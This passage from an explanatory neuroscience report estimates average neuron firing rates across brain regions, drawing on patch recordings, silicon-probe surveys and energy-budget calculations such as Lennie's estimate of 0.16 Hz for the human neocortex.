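| 25% | 1.4 Hz | 2.7 Hz |
| 50% | 2.7 Hz | 5.2 Hz |

These figures are probably too high for the cerebellum as a whole. Lobule V handles signals from the limbs, and walking may not excite granule cells elsewhere as strongly. Both movement averages also come from 13 cells or fewer. The firing rates of Powell and colleagues' seven cells had a standard deviation of 5 Hz, so the standard error of their mean is about 1.9 Hz.

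Even at the lowest of these rates, granule cells would produce more spikes in total than Purkinje cells in the human brain. Estimates of the number of Purkinje cells usually range from about 15 to 30 million. At 77 Hz, they would produce 1.2 to 2.3 billion spikes a second. About 69 billion granule cells firing at 0.12 Hz would produce 8.3 billion, so their rate strongly affects the brain-wide average.

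### How four busy inputs produce so few spikes

A granule cell receives input from about four mossy fibres. Powell and colleagues found that mossy fibres averaged 21 Hz in resting mice, and Beau and colleagues found a similar 17 Hz. Four fibres at 21 Hz would deliver 84 spikes a second. The granule cells showed about 60 input currents a second but fired only once every eight seconds on average, so roughly one input in 500 led to a spike.

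One input is usually too weak to bring a granule cell to threshold. Powell and colleagues measured a resting potential of −67 millivolts in granule cells, and Chen and colleagues found that the effect of each input fades with a time constant of 5.9 milliseconds. Several inputs must therefore arrive within a few milliseconds of one another to make the cell fire. Inhibitory Golgi cells, which averaged 19 Hz in Beau and colleagues' recordings, make the threshold harder to reach.

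This strongly favours busy periods. Suppose that inputs arrive at random and the cell fires only when an input is followed by at least three more within 6 milliseconds. In the nine cells that Powell and colleagues compared directly, the input rate rose from 77.5 per second at rest to 144 during locomotion. At those rates, such coincidences would occur about 0.9 times a second at rest and 8 times a second during locomotion. Output would therefore rise about ninefold when input less than doubled.

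The measured increase was even larger, about sixtyfold, and Powell and colleagues attribute part of it to spillover. When mossy fibres fire rapidly, the transmitter glutamate builds up and spreads beyond the synapses that released it. This spillover produces a slower current that lags behind the fast inputs by about 40 milliseconds and keeps the cell's voltage closer to its firing threshold. In a computer model of a granule cell, the fast currents alone produced 1.0 spike per second and the slow current alone produced 2.7. Together they produced 9.3, more than twice their sum.

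Granule cells therefore tend to fire in bursts. Powell and colleagues found bursts in four of the seven cells they recorded during locomotion, with an average of 12 spikes about 11 milliseconds apart. *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission* (van Beugen, Gao and colleagues, 2013) describes even faster bursts, averaging 530 Hz in an awake rabbit and 358 Hz in an awake mouse. The researchers looked for cells while rotating the rabbit or puffing air at the mouse's whiskers, so these examples are weak evidence of average rates. One 12-spike burst every 100 seconds would give an average of 0.12 Hz.

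Bursts also help granule cells signal to Purkinje cells. In brain slices, van Beugen and colleagues found that a single granule cell spike had about a 17% chance of producing a detectable response in a connected Purkinje cell. The chance rose during the first few spikes of a burst and then fell.

Granule cells that fire sparsely can still give a Purkinje cell a great deal of input, because each Purkinje cell receives input from several hundred thousand parallel fibres, according to Chen and colleagues. With 200,000 inputs firing at 0.12 Hz, a Purkinje cell would receive 24,000 synaptic events a second while the animal sat still.

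### What silicon probes detect in the cerebellum

Newer probes have greatly increased the number of identified cerebellar cells, but hardly any of those cells are granule cells. Beau and colleagues gave selected cell types in mice a light-sensitive protein. They then blocked synapses with drugs, so any cell that still responded quickly to light must have done so directly, not because a neighbour excited it. They used the identified cells to train software that recognises cell types from spike shape, firing pattern and location.

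The method worked well for Purkinje cells, interneurons, Golgi cells and mossy fibres. For granule cells, 82 recordings yielded only three units that passed the quality checks. Beau and colleagues suggest that granule cells are too small, their electrical fields spread too little, and the probe's contacts are poorly suited to picking them up. This differs from the problem with silent pyramidal cells, because the team could not isolate granule cells even when it used light to make them fire.

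Two later probe studies also concentrated on cells other than granule cells. *Neural circuits encode prior knowledge of temporal statistics* (2026) identified 3,226 units in mice, of which 40% were Purkinje cells' complex spikes, 24% were their simple spikes and 21% were probable interneurons. *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum* (2025) reports 520 Purkinje cells, 798 probable interneurons and 1,716 probable mossy fibres in marmosets.

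An average over such units would badly misrepresent the cerebellum. Beau and colleagues' software classified 1,291 units from the sides of the mouse cerebellum as 11% simple spikes, 39% complex spikes, 11% interneurons, 9% Golgi cells and 30% mossy fibres. If each class fired at the mean rate of the identified cells of its type, this mixture would average about 22 Hz. It leaves out the granule cells, which make up most of the tissue, and may count some Purkinje cells twice, once for each kind of spike.

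### Is granule cell activity sparse or dense?

Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus proposed that only a small fraction of granule cells are active at any moment, so that different situations activate different groups of cells. The low resting rates in patch recordings fit this idea, but calcium imaging has often shown many granule cells active together.

Ozden, Dombeck and colleagues (2012), in *Widespread State-Dependent Shifts in Cerebellar Activity in Locomoting Mice*, filmed groups of probable granule cells in awake mice, including 62 in one field of view. Activity increased widely when the mice began to walk. Air puffs and loud claps also activated many cells when the mice were at rest, but had much less effect when they were walking.

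Selection may have inflated the share of active cells in some of this work. Ozden and colleagues used two calcium indicators. With one, a dye, they counted only granule cells that showed at least one calcium signal during the recording, which excluded silent cells. With the other, a protein made by the cells, they chose cells by shape, which avoided this bias. Granule cells are also tightly packed and only a few micrometres across, so light from one cell can contaminate the signal from its neighbour. Imaging can also underestimate activity, because it may miss isolated spikes.

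Separating resting from moving animals resolves much of the apparent conflict. Patch recordings also show widespread changes during movement. Whisking raised the voltage in 26 of the 32 granule cells that Chen and colleagues recorded in whole-cell mode, and locomotion increased the input to all nine cells in which Powell and colleagues measured it. But a higher voltage does not always lead to spikes, and only about a third of Chen and colleagues' granule cells fired more during whisking.

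Imaging is also better at showing which cells were active than how often they fired. If half of all granule cells fired one 12-spike burst every 20 seconds, a 20-second film would show dense activity, but the average rate across all granule cells would be only 0.3 Hz.

Input to the interneurons provides an indirect check on the granule cell firing rate. Jelitai and colleagues found that the interneurons received about 190 excitatory inputs a second while the mice were still. If all of these came from granule cells firing at 0.14 Hz, each interneuron would need about 1,400 granule cell connections, or more if some spikes failed to produce a response. Jelitai and colleagues suggest that the interneurons either receive input from a large population of granule cells or receive transmitter that synapses release without a spike. Alternatively, the 13 granule cells they recorded may have been quieter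 than average.

The patch recordings are better evidence for firing rates because they count individual spikes and include silent cells. The three sets of recordings that could include silent cells cover 72 granule cells at rest, with a pooled average of about 0.4 Hz. Six cells in one area produced most of those spikes. A resting average of several hertz would be hard to reconcile with these data, but anything from 0.1 Hz to about 1 Hz remains plausible for mice.

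## Which neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum fire continuously?

Outside the cortex and cerebellum, the neurons that fire fastest continuously are mainly in the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain that help select and control movements. Neurons in several of these nuclei fire tens of times a second even when a person lies still. Dopamine and serotonin neurons also fire continuously, but only a few times a second. Most neurons in the striatum, the largest of the basal ganglia, are nearly silent. Azevedo and colleagues counted 0.69 billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, a total that includes all of these cells.

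### The basal ganglia

Neurons in the internal segment of the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata, which provide most of the output of the basal ganglia, fire constantly and so constantly inhibit the thalamus and parts of the brainstem. The striatum, which receives input from the cortex and thalamus, can release those targets because its projection neurons inhibit the output cells and interrupt their firing. Striatal projection neurons also inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus. The subthalamic nucleus excites both output nuclei.

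Most human data come from surgery for deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant an electrode to treat Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder. They often lower a fine recording electrode first and use the firing to tell which nucleus it has reached. *Altered Neuronal Firing Pattern of the Basal Ganglia Nucleus Plays a Role* (Li, Zhuang and Li, 2015) describes a typical route to the subthalamic nucleus. Activity rises sharply as the electrode enters the nucleus, then stops for 0.5 to 3 millimetres after the electrode leaves it. Fast tonic firing then shows that the tip has reached the pars reticulata.

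Li and colleagues recorded 295 neurons in 30 awake patients with Parkinson's disease who had taken no medication for 12 hours. They sorted the cells by firing pattern, and weighting each pattern's mean rate by its number of cells gives an average of 57 Hz in the internal segment of the globus pallidus and 54 Hz in the subthalamic nucleus. The slowest cell in either nucleus fired at 8 Hz and the fastest at 176 Hz, a much narrower range than in the cortex. The team analysed only clear, stable recordings of active cells, so the sample excluded silent neurons.

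| Nucleus | Subjects | Condition | Mean rate | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal segment | Humans | Parkinson's disease, awake | 57 Hz | 80 |
| Subthalamic nucleus | Humans | Parkinson's disease, awake | 54 Hz | 215 |
| Internal segment | Children | Acquired dystonia | 5–10 Hz | – |
| Internal segment | Monkeys | Healthy | 57.3 Hz | – |
| Internal segment | Monkeys | Dopamine neurons destroyed | 77.9 Hz | – |
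| Internal segment | Rats | Healthy | 28.0 Hz | – |
| Internal segment | Rats | Dopamine neurons destroyed | 29.3 Hz | – |

The low rate in children comes from *Differences in globus pallidus neuronal firing rates and patterns* (McClelland, Valentin and colleagues, 2016), which reports recordings from 44 children with dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions. *A Computational Model of Deep-Brain Stimulation for Acquired Dystonia in Children* cites that paper's range of 5 to 10 Hz for acquired dystonia, which results from brain injury or illness. It also notes that an electrode can pass through the whole internal segment without detecting a spike. The disease may have silenced the faster cells. Anaesthesia could also lower the rate, because surgeons often operate on children under general anaesthetic. A study cited in *Neural Circuit and Clinical Insights from Intraoperative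 Recordings During Deep Brain Stimulation* found that subthalamic neurons fired significantly less under propofol than in awake patients.

Cells in the pars reticulata of the substantia nigra and the external segment of the globus pallidus also fire at tens of hertz in awake monkeys, though many in the external segment pause from time to time. Cells in all these nuclei can keep firing without excitatory input, as Purkinje cells do.

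Most striatal projection neurons, by contrast, fire less than once a second on average, and many stay silent for minutes. Their resting voltage is far below the firing threshold, so many excitatory inputs have to arrive together to produce a spike. They make up the great majority of neurons in the striatum and greatly outnumber the fast cells of the pallidum and subthalamic nucleus. The average over the whole basal ganglia is therefore much closer to the striatal rate than to 50 Hz. The striatum's own fast-spiking interneurons average roughly 10 Hz in macaques, but there are too few of them to raise that average much.

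### How Parkinson's disease changes the rates

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra. According to the standard model, this loss makes the subthalamic nucleus more active, so it excites the output nuclei more strongly. They should then fire faster and inhibit the thalamus more, which would make movement harder.

The animal evidence for faster firing is mixed. *The Origin of Abnormal Beta Oscillations in the Parkinsonian Corticobasal Ganglia Circuits*, a review, cites a study in which the internal segment fired 36% faster in monkeys given MPTP, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. In rats given a different toxin, the rate did not change significantly. The firing pattern changed in both species, shifting from steady firing to bursts in monkeys.

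No comparable human baseline exists, because surgeons don't put these electrodes into healthy brains. Li and colleagues' average of 57 Hz matches the rate in healthy monkeys, but Parkinson's disease could still change the human rate, since healthy people could have a lower rate than monkeys, as rats do.

Long-term treatment also seems to affect the rates. Half of Li and colleagues' patients had severe dyskinesia, involuntary movements caused by the drug levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. In these patients, 17 of 43 internal segment neurons fired slowly or in widely spaced groups, compared with 2 of 37 in the others. If the remaining cells fired at the same average rate in both groups, the overall averages would be about 50 Hz with dyskinesia and 65 Hz without it. The same calculation for the subthalamic nucleus gives 48 and 58 Hz. The patients with dyskinesia had also been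 ill for longer and took twice as much levodopa, so dyskinesia may not be the cause of these differences.

A low firing rate alone cannot explain dyskinesia. If it could, destroying part of the internal segment should make the involuntary movements worse, but it relieves them. Li and colleagues therefore argue that the pattern of firing matters as well as its rate.

### Thalamic relay cells and the amygdala

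Thalamic relay cells, which pass signals to the cortex, fire in two modes. In tonic mode, which is more common in waking, the cell's voltage is close to threshold and the firing rate follows the strength of the input. In burst mode, which is more common in non-REM sleep, the voltage has been lower for about a tenth of a second or longer, which makes a set of calcium channels ready to open. The next excitatory input opens them, and the calcium current drives a rapid burst of spikes.

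Spikes within a burst may come at 250 Hz, but a relay cell that fires one burst of four spikes every second averages only 4 Hz. Relay cells in awake animals typically average several hertz to a few tens of hertz, depending on the nucleus and the input.

Irregular firing is also common in the thalamus of awake mice. Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026), in *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, recorded 24,248 units and excluded periods that resembled sleep. The thalamus still had a much larger share of "bursty" units than expected by chance. Their measure reflects how uneven the gaps between spikes are, so it does not prove that the calcium channels caused the bursts.

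Surgeons can also reach the human thalamus. In *Properties of oscillatory neuronal activity in the basal ganglia and thalamus*, Du, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) studied rhythmic firing in the thalamus and two of the basal ganglia in 29 patients with Parkinson's disease. The thalamic recordings, like those from the basal ganglia, therefore come from a diseased circuit.

Neurons in the amygdala, a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe involved in emotion, fire more like those in the cortex. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 1.5 Hz for 439 units in 23 surgical patients, with the middle half between 0.6 and 3.7 Hz. These quartiles fit a lognormal distribution with a mean of about 3.7 Hz. Some units contain spikes from several neurons, so the true mean for single cells is probably lower. The median is within the range of 0.5 to 4 Hz that *State of Brain Emulation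 Report 2025* gives for typical average rates in human cortical and hippocampal recordings.

### Dopamine, serotonin and brainstem sensory neurons

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire at a few hertz without needing excitatory input. An unexpected reward can trigger a short burst, and the absence of an expected reward can cause a pause. Like Purkinje cells, they can therefore signal by raising or lowering their firing rate, though less quickly.

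Researchers can record from the human substantia nigra during surgery, as they did in 25 patients for *Electrophysiological evidence for functionally distinct neuronal populations in the human substantia nigra*. But all 25 had Parkinson's disease and had therefore lost many of their dopamine neurons. The remaining neurons may not fire at the normal rate.

Many serotonin neurons, which lie along the midline of the brainstem, fire regularly at about 1 to 3 Hz in quiet waking. They slow down in non-REM sleep and almost stop in REM sleep, when many cortical neurons speed up. Their average rate over a whole day is therefore lower than their waking rate.

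Neurons that process balance fire much faster. Sensory cells in the inner ear release transmitter continuously, so even when the head is still, the nerve fibres from the balance organs fire at tens of hertz, and close to 100 Hz in monkeys. Turning the head raises or lowers the rate, depending on the direction. Many neurons in the vestibular nuclei, where most of these fibres end, also fire at tens of hertz at rest. Part of the vestibular nuclei lies in the medulla, which Azevedo and colleagues did not include in their count.

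Firing rates vary more among auditory neurons. In silence, some auditory nerve fibres hardly fire, while others reach several tens of hertz or more. Loud sounds can drive many of them above 100 Hz. Some brainstem cells that compare the timing of sounds at the two ears can follow rapid inputs because they have fast potassium channels like those of fast-spiking interneurons. Their average rate depends heavily on how much sound the animal hears. A whole-brain average should exclude the nerve fibres for hearing and balance, because their cell bodies are outside the brain, but include the brainstem cells they excite.

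### The International Brain Laboratory survey

Most of these rates come from separate studies that used different methods. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, recorded across the mouse brain with one method and one task, in which mice turned a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve laboratories inserted 699 Neuropixels probes into 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. These areas make up 95% of the brain's volume, according to *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025).

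Spike sorting produced 621,733 units. The paper's abstract calls them neurons, but many contain spikes from several cells. Only 75,708 (12%) passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron, which required spikes larger than 50 microvolts, few signs of missing spikes, and few pairs of spikes too close together to have come from one cell.

Firing rates seem to differ between regions for biological reasons. In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, ten laboratories recorded along the same planned track through the visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. The rates did not differ significantly between laboratories in any region. Software could identify the region, but not the laboratory, from five features of the recordings, including firing rate.

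*BrainWideBench* (2026), which reuses the survey to test AI models of brain activity, reports 601,124 units from probes that passed quality checks. Of these, 446,311 fired at 1 Hz or more, so about 26% were slower. The true share of slow neurons is probably higher, because some units combine spikes from several cells, which raises their measured rate. In O'Connor and colleagues' pipette recordings from mouse barrel cortex, 44% of neurons fired below 1 Hz.

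Neurons that fire below 1 Hz are even rarer among well-isolated units. After also applying the unit quality tests, *BrainWideBench* kept 67,160 units that fired at 1 Hz or more. The full survey had 75,708 well-isolated neurons across all firing rates, so at most about 11% of them fired below 1 Hz. Part of the difference comes from sessions and probes that *BrainWideBench* excluded.

One of the tests helps to explain why so few slow neurons remain. It requires 90% confidence that less than 10% of a unit's spikes came from other cells, based on the number of pairs of spikes that are too close together. A slow unit produces so few close pairs that even a perfect recording may not give enough evidence. If a unit fires at rate *r* for *T* seconds and 10% of its spikes are foreign, the expected number of pairs closer than *τ* seconds is about

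0.2 × *r*² × *T* × *τ*

If no such pairs appear, the expected number must be at least 2.3 to rule out that much contamination with 90% confidence, because e^(−2.3) is about 0.1. The recordings in *BrainWideBench* average about 4,900 seconds per unit. At that length, a unit must fire at about 0.5 Hz or more to pass with a gap of 10 milliseconds, the longest the test allows, and at 1.1 Hz or more with a gap of 2 milliseconds. The test therefore rejects almost every neuron that fires below 0.5 Hz, even if the recording is clean.

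This affects some regions much more than others. Most pallidal neurons fire fast enough to pass, but most striatal projection neurons don't, so an average over the well-isolated striatal units would overestimate the region's firing rate. Angelaki and colleagues add that well-isolated neurons were harder to obtain in some regions, and that sorting may be harder where cells are densely packed. Larger regions also received more probes. A plain average over the survey's units would therefore reflect probe placement and sorting as well as brain activity.

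The survey also cannot give a separate rate for dopamine or serotonin neurons. The probes passed through some of the regions that contain them, but the team did not identify which transmitter each cell releases.

Firing rates also vary with age. *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* (Zang, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) added recordings from older mice to the survey's data, for a total of 149 mice aged 3 to 20 months. Rates rose with age in the striatum, midbrain and hippocampus, but fell in two areas of the thalamus.

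### Neurons that do not spike

Some neurons have no firing rate because they signal without spikes. In the retina, the light-sensitive cells and most of the cells that process their signals use graded voltages, which rise and fall smoothly with the input. Their synapses release more transmitter as the voltage rises and less as it falls. This works because the cells are short, so the signal fades little before reaching the synapse. Retinal ganglion cells use spikes because their signals must travel several centimetres to the brain.

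Recording a retinal cell that signals without spikes as 0 Hz would wrongly imply that it was inactive, since it may release transmitter continuously. The retina lies outside the brain tissue that Azevedo and colleagues counted, so its cells do not affect the per-neuron average. Graded signalling also occurs inside the brain. For example, granule cells of the olfactory bulb can release transmitter from their dendrites without firing a full spike. Spike-based counts of synaptic events omit this transmission.

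## How does the brain's energy supply limit the average firing rate?

Electrodes can miss quiet neurons, but measurements of the brain's energy use include every neuron. Dividing the ATP available for spikes by the ATP each spike uses gives the average firing rate that the supply can sustain. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated this rate for the human neocortex as 0.16 Hz, or about one spike per neuron every six seconds. The calculation depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so it is better evidence that the average is low than that it is close to 0.16 Hz.

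### Why a spike uses energy

After a spike, the sodium–potassium pump, a protein in the membrane, pushes out the sodium that flowed in and brings back the potassium that flowed out. It uses one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions it pushes out, according to Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

A spike also makes ions flow in other neurons. When it reaches a synapse, calcium enters the end of the axon and can trigger the release of a vesicle, a packet of transmitter. At most synapses in the cortex the transmitter is glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving neuron and lets sodium in. That neuron then uses ATP to pump the sodium out. Support cells called astrocytes take up the used glutamate and convert it into a form that neurons can recycle, which uses more ATP. Researchers attribute the energy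 used in all these steps to the original spike.

Silent neurons use energy too. Sodium constantly leaks in through the membrane, and the pumps have to remove it to maintain the resting potential, the steady voltage between spikes. Cells also need energy for "housekeeping", such as making fats and rebuilding their internal skeleton. Only about half of the brain's energy use relates directly to processing information, according to Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*. For any piece of brain tissue, then:

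energy use = housekeeping + resting potentials + (number of neurons × firing rate × cost per spike)

A researcher who knows every other term can solve this equation for the firing rate.

### The rodent budget and its 4 Hz

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) published the first detailed budget of this kind in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They used the equation in the other direction, assuming a firing rate for rodent neurons and predicting how much energy the neurons would use.

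To find the energy used by the electrical pulse itself, they calculated that at least 288 million sodium ions must enter a neuron for a spike to start and spread through it. They multiplied this by four to allow for the overlap between the sodium and potassium currents. That factor came from the squid giant axon, and later work found it too high for mammals. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) quotes the result, about 1.15 billion sodium ions, which take 384 million ATP molecules to pump out.

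At 4 Hz, these pulses use about 1.5 billion ATP a second, or 47% of the 3.29 billion that Attwell and Laughlin estimated each neuron uses for signalling. The effects of glutamate on receiving neurons take another 34%, resting potentials 13% and glutamate recycling 3%. Most of the remainder goes to handling calcium that enters the ends of axons. These percentages apply only at 4 Hz, because the energy used by everything except resting potentials rises with the firing rate. At 1 Hz, resting potentials would take about 37% of the signalling energy.

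Attwell and Laughlin based the 4 Hz figure on recordings from freely moving rats. The BioNumbers database entry *Mean action potential firing rates of cortical neurons in freely moving rats* quotes their explanation that mean rates during natural behaviour "are known only approximately". Single cortical units fired at 0.15 to 16 Hz, and the averages for different areas and studies ranged from 1.5 to 4 Hz. So 4 Hz was the highest of these averages, and even the lower ones were probably too high because spike sorting tends to miss quiet neurons. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* (2008) notes that the recordings it relies on have a similar bias, and that the missing cells could make its energy estimates too high.

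The energy budget's total is consistent with an average rate of 4 Hz. BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex* gives the total as 3.29 billion ATP per neuron per second, or 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. Measured values for the neocortex are 33 to 50 micromoles, according to BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage*, so some energy is left for housekeeping. At 1 Hz, the same budget would predict only about 10 micromoles. But this agreement does not confirm the firing rate, because the energy used per spike was also an estimate. The total would be the same if neurons fired at 8 Hz and each spike used half as much energy.

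Later writers often reused the 4 Hz figure, and some dropped the warning that came with it. Howarth and colleagues still wrote that they "assumed" 4 Hz. In the same year, a review by Julia Harris, Renaud Jolivet and David Attwell used 4 Hz in an example based on "typical physiological values", a phrase that BioNumbers' *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse* reproduces. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* (2017) repeats the range of 1.5 to 4 Hz but also says that each neuron may fire around 350,000 times a day, which is about 4 Hz. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) says that "our neurons" have an average firing rate of 4 Hz, without mentioning rats or that the figure was assumed.

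*The Energy Homeostasis Principle* (2019) and *Synapses* (2022), a review of how synapses use energy, are more careful and present 4 Hz as an assumption. None of these works adds a new measurement of the rate, so the number of papers that mention 4 Hz is not evidence that the figure is right, especially for humans.

### Lennie's calculation for the human cortex

Lennie started from the measured energy use of the human cortex and solved for the firing rate.

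| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the neocortex | 190,000 mm² × 2.5 mm thick, at 1 g per cm³ | 475 g |
| ATP produced per gram | 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute × 30 ATP per glucose | 12 micromoles a minute |
| ATP produced by the whole neocortex | 475 g × 12 micromoles per gram | 3.4 × 10^21 molecules a minute |
| ATP used by the sodium–potassium pump | Half of the total | 1.7 × 10^21 a minute |
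| ATP used to maintain resting potentials | Neurons and astrocytes together | 1.3 × 10^21 a minute |
| ATP left to pump out ions after spikes | Pump total minus resting potentials | 3.9 × 10^20 a minute |
| Spikes in the whole neocortex | Divided by 2.2 × 10^9 ATP per spike | 1.8 × 10^11 a minute |
| Average firing rate | Divided by 1.9 × 10^10 neurons and 60 seconds | 0.16 Hz |

The glucose figure comes from scans of people at rest. The pump's share of energy use comes from experiments with ouabain, a drug that stops the pump and reduces the brain's energy use by about half. No one had measured the energy needed to maintain resting potentials in human neurons, so Lennie scaled up the rat figure in proportion to membrane area. That gave 860 million ATP a second for each neuron and 310 million for each astrocyte.

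He scaled up the cost of a spike in a similar way. Human cortical neurons have axons and dendrites about 2.5 times as long as those of rodents, with 100 millimetres of axon inside the cortex and 10 millimetres of dendrite. Each neuron makes 17,500 synapses on average, because Lennie assumed 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. He also assumed that a spike releases transmitter at only half of the synapses it reaches. The full cost came to 2.4 billion ATP:

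| Process | Share of the cost | ATP per spike |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out sodium that enters receiving neurons | 52% | 1.2 billion |
| Restoring ions along the axon | 33% | 0.8 billion |
| Restoring ions in the dendrites | 6% | 0.14 billion |
| Releasing transmitter | 5% | 0.12 billion |
| Recycling transmitter | 4% | 0.10 billion |
| Restoring ions in the cell body | 0.25% | 0.006 billion |

Lennie's calculation of the firing rate uses 2.2 billion ATP molecules per spike instead of 2.4 billion because it divides up only the ATP available to the pump. The lower figure leaves out the 9% used to release and recycle transmitter, so the two figures measure different things, although AI Impacts calls the difference a small error.

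By this estimate, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat spike, and maintaining a human neuron's resting potential uses 2.6 times as much. The energy supply per neuron is not correspondingly larger. By Lennie's figures, each human cortical neuron receives about 3.0 billion ATP a second for all purposes, including its share of the astrocytes' needs, while Attwell and Laughlin's rat neuron used 3.29 billion for signalling alone. A single human spike therefore uses as much energy as the neuron receives in 0.8 seconds.

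This difference in energy use is the main reason to expect lower firing rates in humans than in rats. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) cites later estimates that fit this expectation, with excitatory cortical neurons averaging about 4.3 Hz in resting rats and 1.15 Hz in resting humans. The human estimate is still seven times Lennie's figure.

### A small difference between two large numbers

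The energy available for spikes is 1.7 × 10^21 minus the 1.3 × 10^21 used to maintain resting potentials. Because the difference is small, a percentage error in either number causes a percentage error several times larger in the result. If resting potentials use 10% more energy than Lennie estimated, the sustainable rate would fall by about a third, to 0.11 Hz. If they use 30% more, almost no energy would remain for spikes.

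The pump's share of the energy has an equally large effect. Published values ranged from 40% to 60%, and Lennie calculated what would happen at each end of the range. At 40%, the average rate would be 0.02 Hz, or one spike every 50 seconds. At 60%, it would be 0.30 Hz. The supplement to the paper tests other assumptions as well:

| Assumption | Lennie's value | Alternative | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
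| Pump's share of cortical energy | 50% | 40% | 0.02 Hz |
| Pump's share of cortical energy | 50% | 60% | 0.30 Hz |
| Glucose use per gram per minute | 0.40 micromoles | 0.60 micromoles | 0.51 Hz |
| Synapses where a spike releases no transmitter | 50% | 20% | 0.12 Hz |
| Synapses where a spike releases no transmitter | 50% | 80% | 0.24 Hz |
| Density of neurons | 40,000 per mm³ | 20,000 per mm³ | 0.23 Hz |
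| Thickness of axons and dendrites | As in rodents | 25% thicker, same total volume | 0.26 Hz |
| Axons in the cortex with an insulating myelin sheath | None | All | 0.18 Hz |

Lennie concluded that no single uncertainty has a large effect. That is fair for the last five rows, which change the rate by less than a factor of two, but harder to accept for the first and third, where plausible values cut the rate to an eighth or triple it. Lennie also called his estimate of resting energy use "less firm" than the other inputs and noted that it may be too low, in which case the true rate would be below 0.16 Hz.

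Lennie also combined several assumptions that all favour a higher rate. He assumed that spikes released transmitter at only a quarter of synapses, a quarter of the axons had myelin, and axons and dendrites were 25% thicker. He also set glucose use at 0.50 micromoles per gram per minute and the pump's share of the energy at 60%. Together, these assumptions raised the average to 0.94 Hz, six times the main estimate. Even under conditions like these, an average of 3.1 Hz in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If Lennie's estimates of energy use are even roughly right, the 4 Hz from the rodent budget cannot apply to the human cortex.

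In the supplement, Lennie considered whether spikes might use less energy in stellate cells, a group that includes many inhibitory interneurons. Halving the energy per spike in these cells raised the average rate only to 0.17 Hz, because they are a small minority. But that calculation assumes that all cell types fire equally often, and in the recordings from mouse barrel cortex, parvalbumin cells alone produced about half of the spikes. If half of all spikes in the human cortex used half as much energy, the average energy per spike would fall by a quarter and the sustainable rate would rise to 0.21 Hz. That is still low, but the increase is five times the one Lennie found.

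A simpler calculation skips the subtraction and assumes that the cortex uses all of its energy on spikes and none on resting potentials or housekeeping. In that case, 3.4 × 10^21 ATP a minute would fuel about 1.2 spikes per neuron per second. AI Impacts uses a similar argument to conclude that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than 1 Hz. This limit does not depend on the pump's share or the energy used at rest, but it does depend on the energy used per spike. If each spike used half as much energy, the limit would be 2.5 Hz.

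Researchers disagree widely about how much energy goes to spikes. Lennie's budget puts the share at 13%. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's activity at rest, reports that other approaches attribute 60% to 80% of the brain's energy to signalling driven by spikes, although it advises caution about that estimate. If the cortex used those shares, and each spike took as much energy as Lennie calculated, they would support an average rate of 0.75 to 1 Hz.

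Other researchers have cited Lennie's estimate as if it were a measured firing rate, as they did with the 4 Hz figure. *Optimizing BCPNN Learning Rule for Memory Access* (2020), which describes a computer model of memory, cites Lennie for an average of "likely around 0.1 Hz" in higher areas of the cortex. Lennie recorded no neurons for the estimate. It is a per-neuron average for the whole neocortex, not only its higher areas, and it excludes the cerebellum and the rest of the brain.

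### How many neurons can be active at once

Lennie was mainly interested in what the average implied about how the cortex represents information. Neurons in monkeys performing a task can fire at up to 100 Hz for short periods. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz, as a strong signal. If the average cannot exceed 0.16 Hz, at most 0.16/50, or 1 in 312 neurons, can signal this strongly at the same time. That is about 60 million of the 19 billion neurons, and it requires all the others to be silent. With the favourable assumptions that gave 0.94 Hz, the fraction would be about 1 in 53.

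Attwell and Laughlin had estimated a much higher limit for rodents, with up to 15% of neurons active at once. They and others had also modeled which fraction would be most efficient, since activating very few neurons saves spikes but limits how many different things a group can represent. Lennie reported that two of these models, using his estimates of energy use in humans, gave a best fraction of 1% to 4%.

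The human cortex does not get enough energy for 3% of the neurons throughout it to fire at 50 Hz at once. That would bring the average rate to 1.5 Hz and roughly double the cortex's energy use. Lennie calculated that less than a tenth of the cortex could be this active at once, with the rest staying quiet.

The visual cortex's glucose use rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness or closed eyes to watching a flickering pattern. If the neurons were silent beforehand, the extra energy would support an average of 0.80 Hz, enough for 1 neuron in 63 to fire at 50 Hz. Lennie also considered a higher starting rate of 3 Hz, the average for 230 neurons in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques. In that case, the extra energy would support another 2 Hz, enough for 1 neuron in 25 to fire at 50 Hz. He thought 1 in 63 more likely, because spontaneously active cells are easier to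 find with electrodes.

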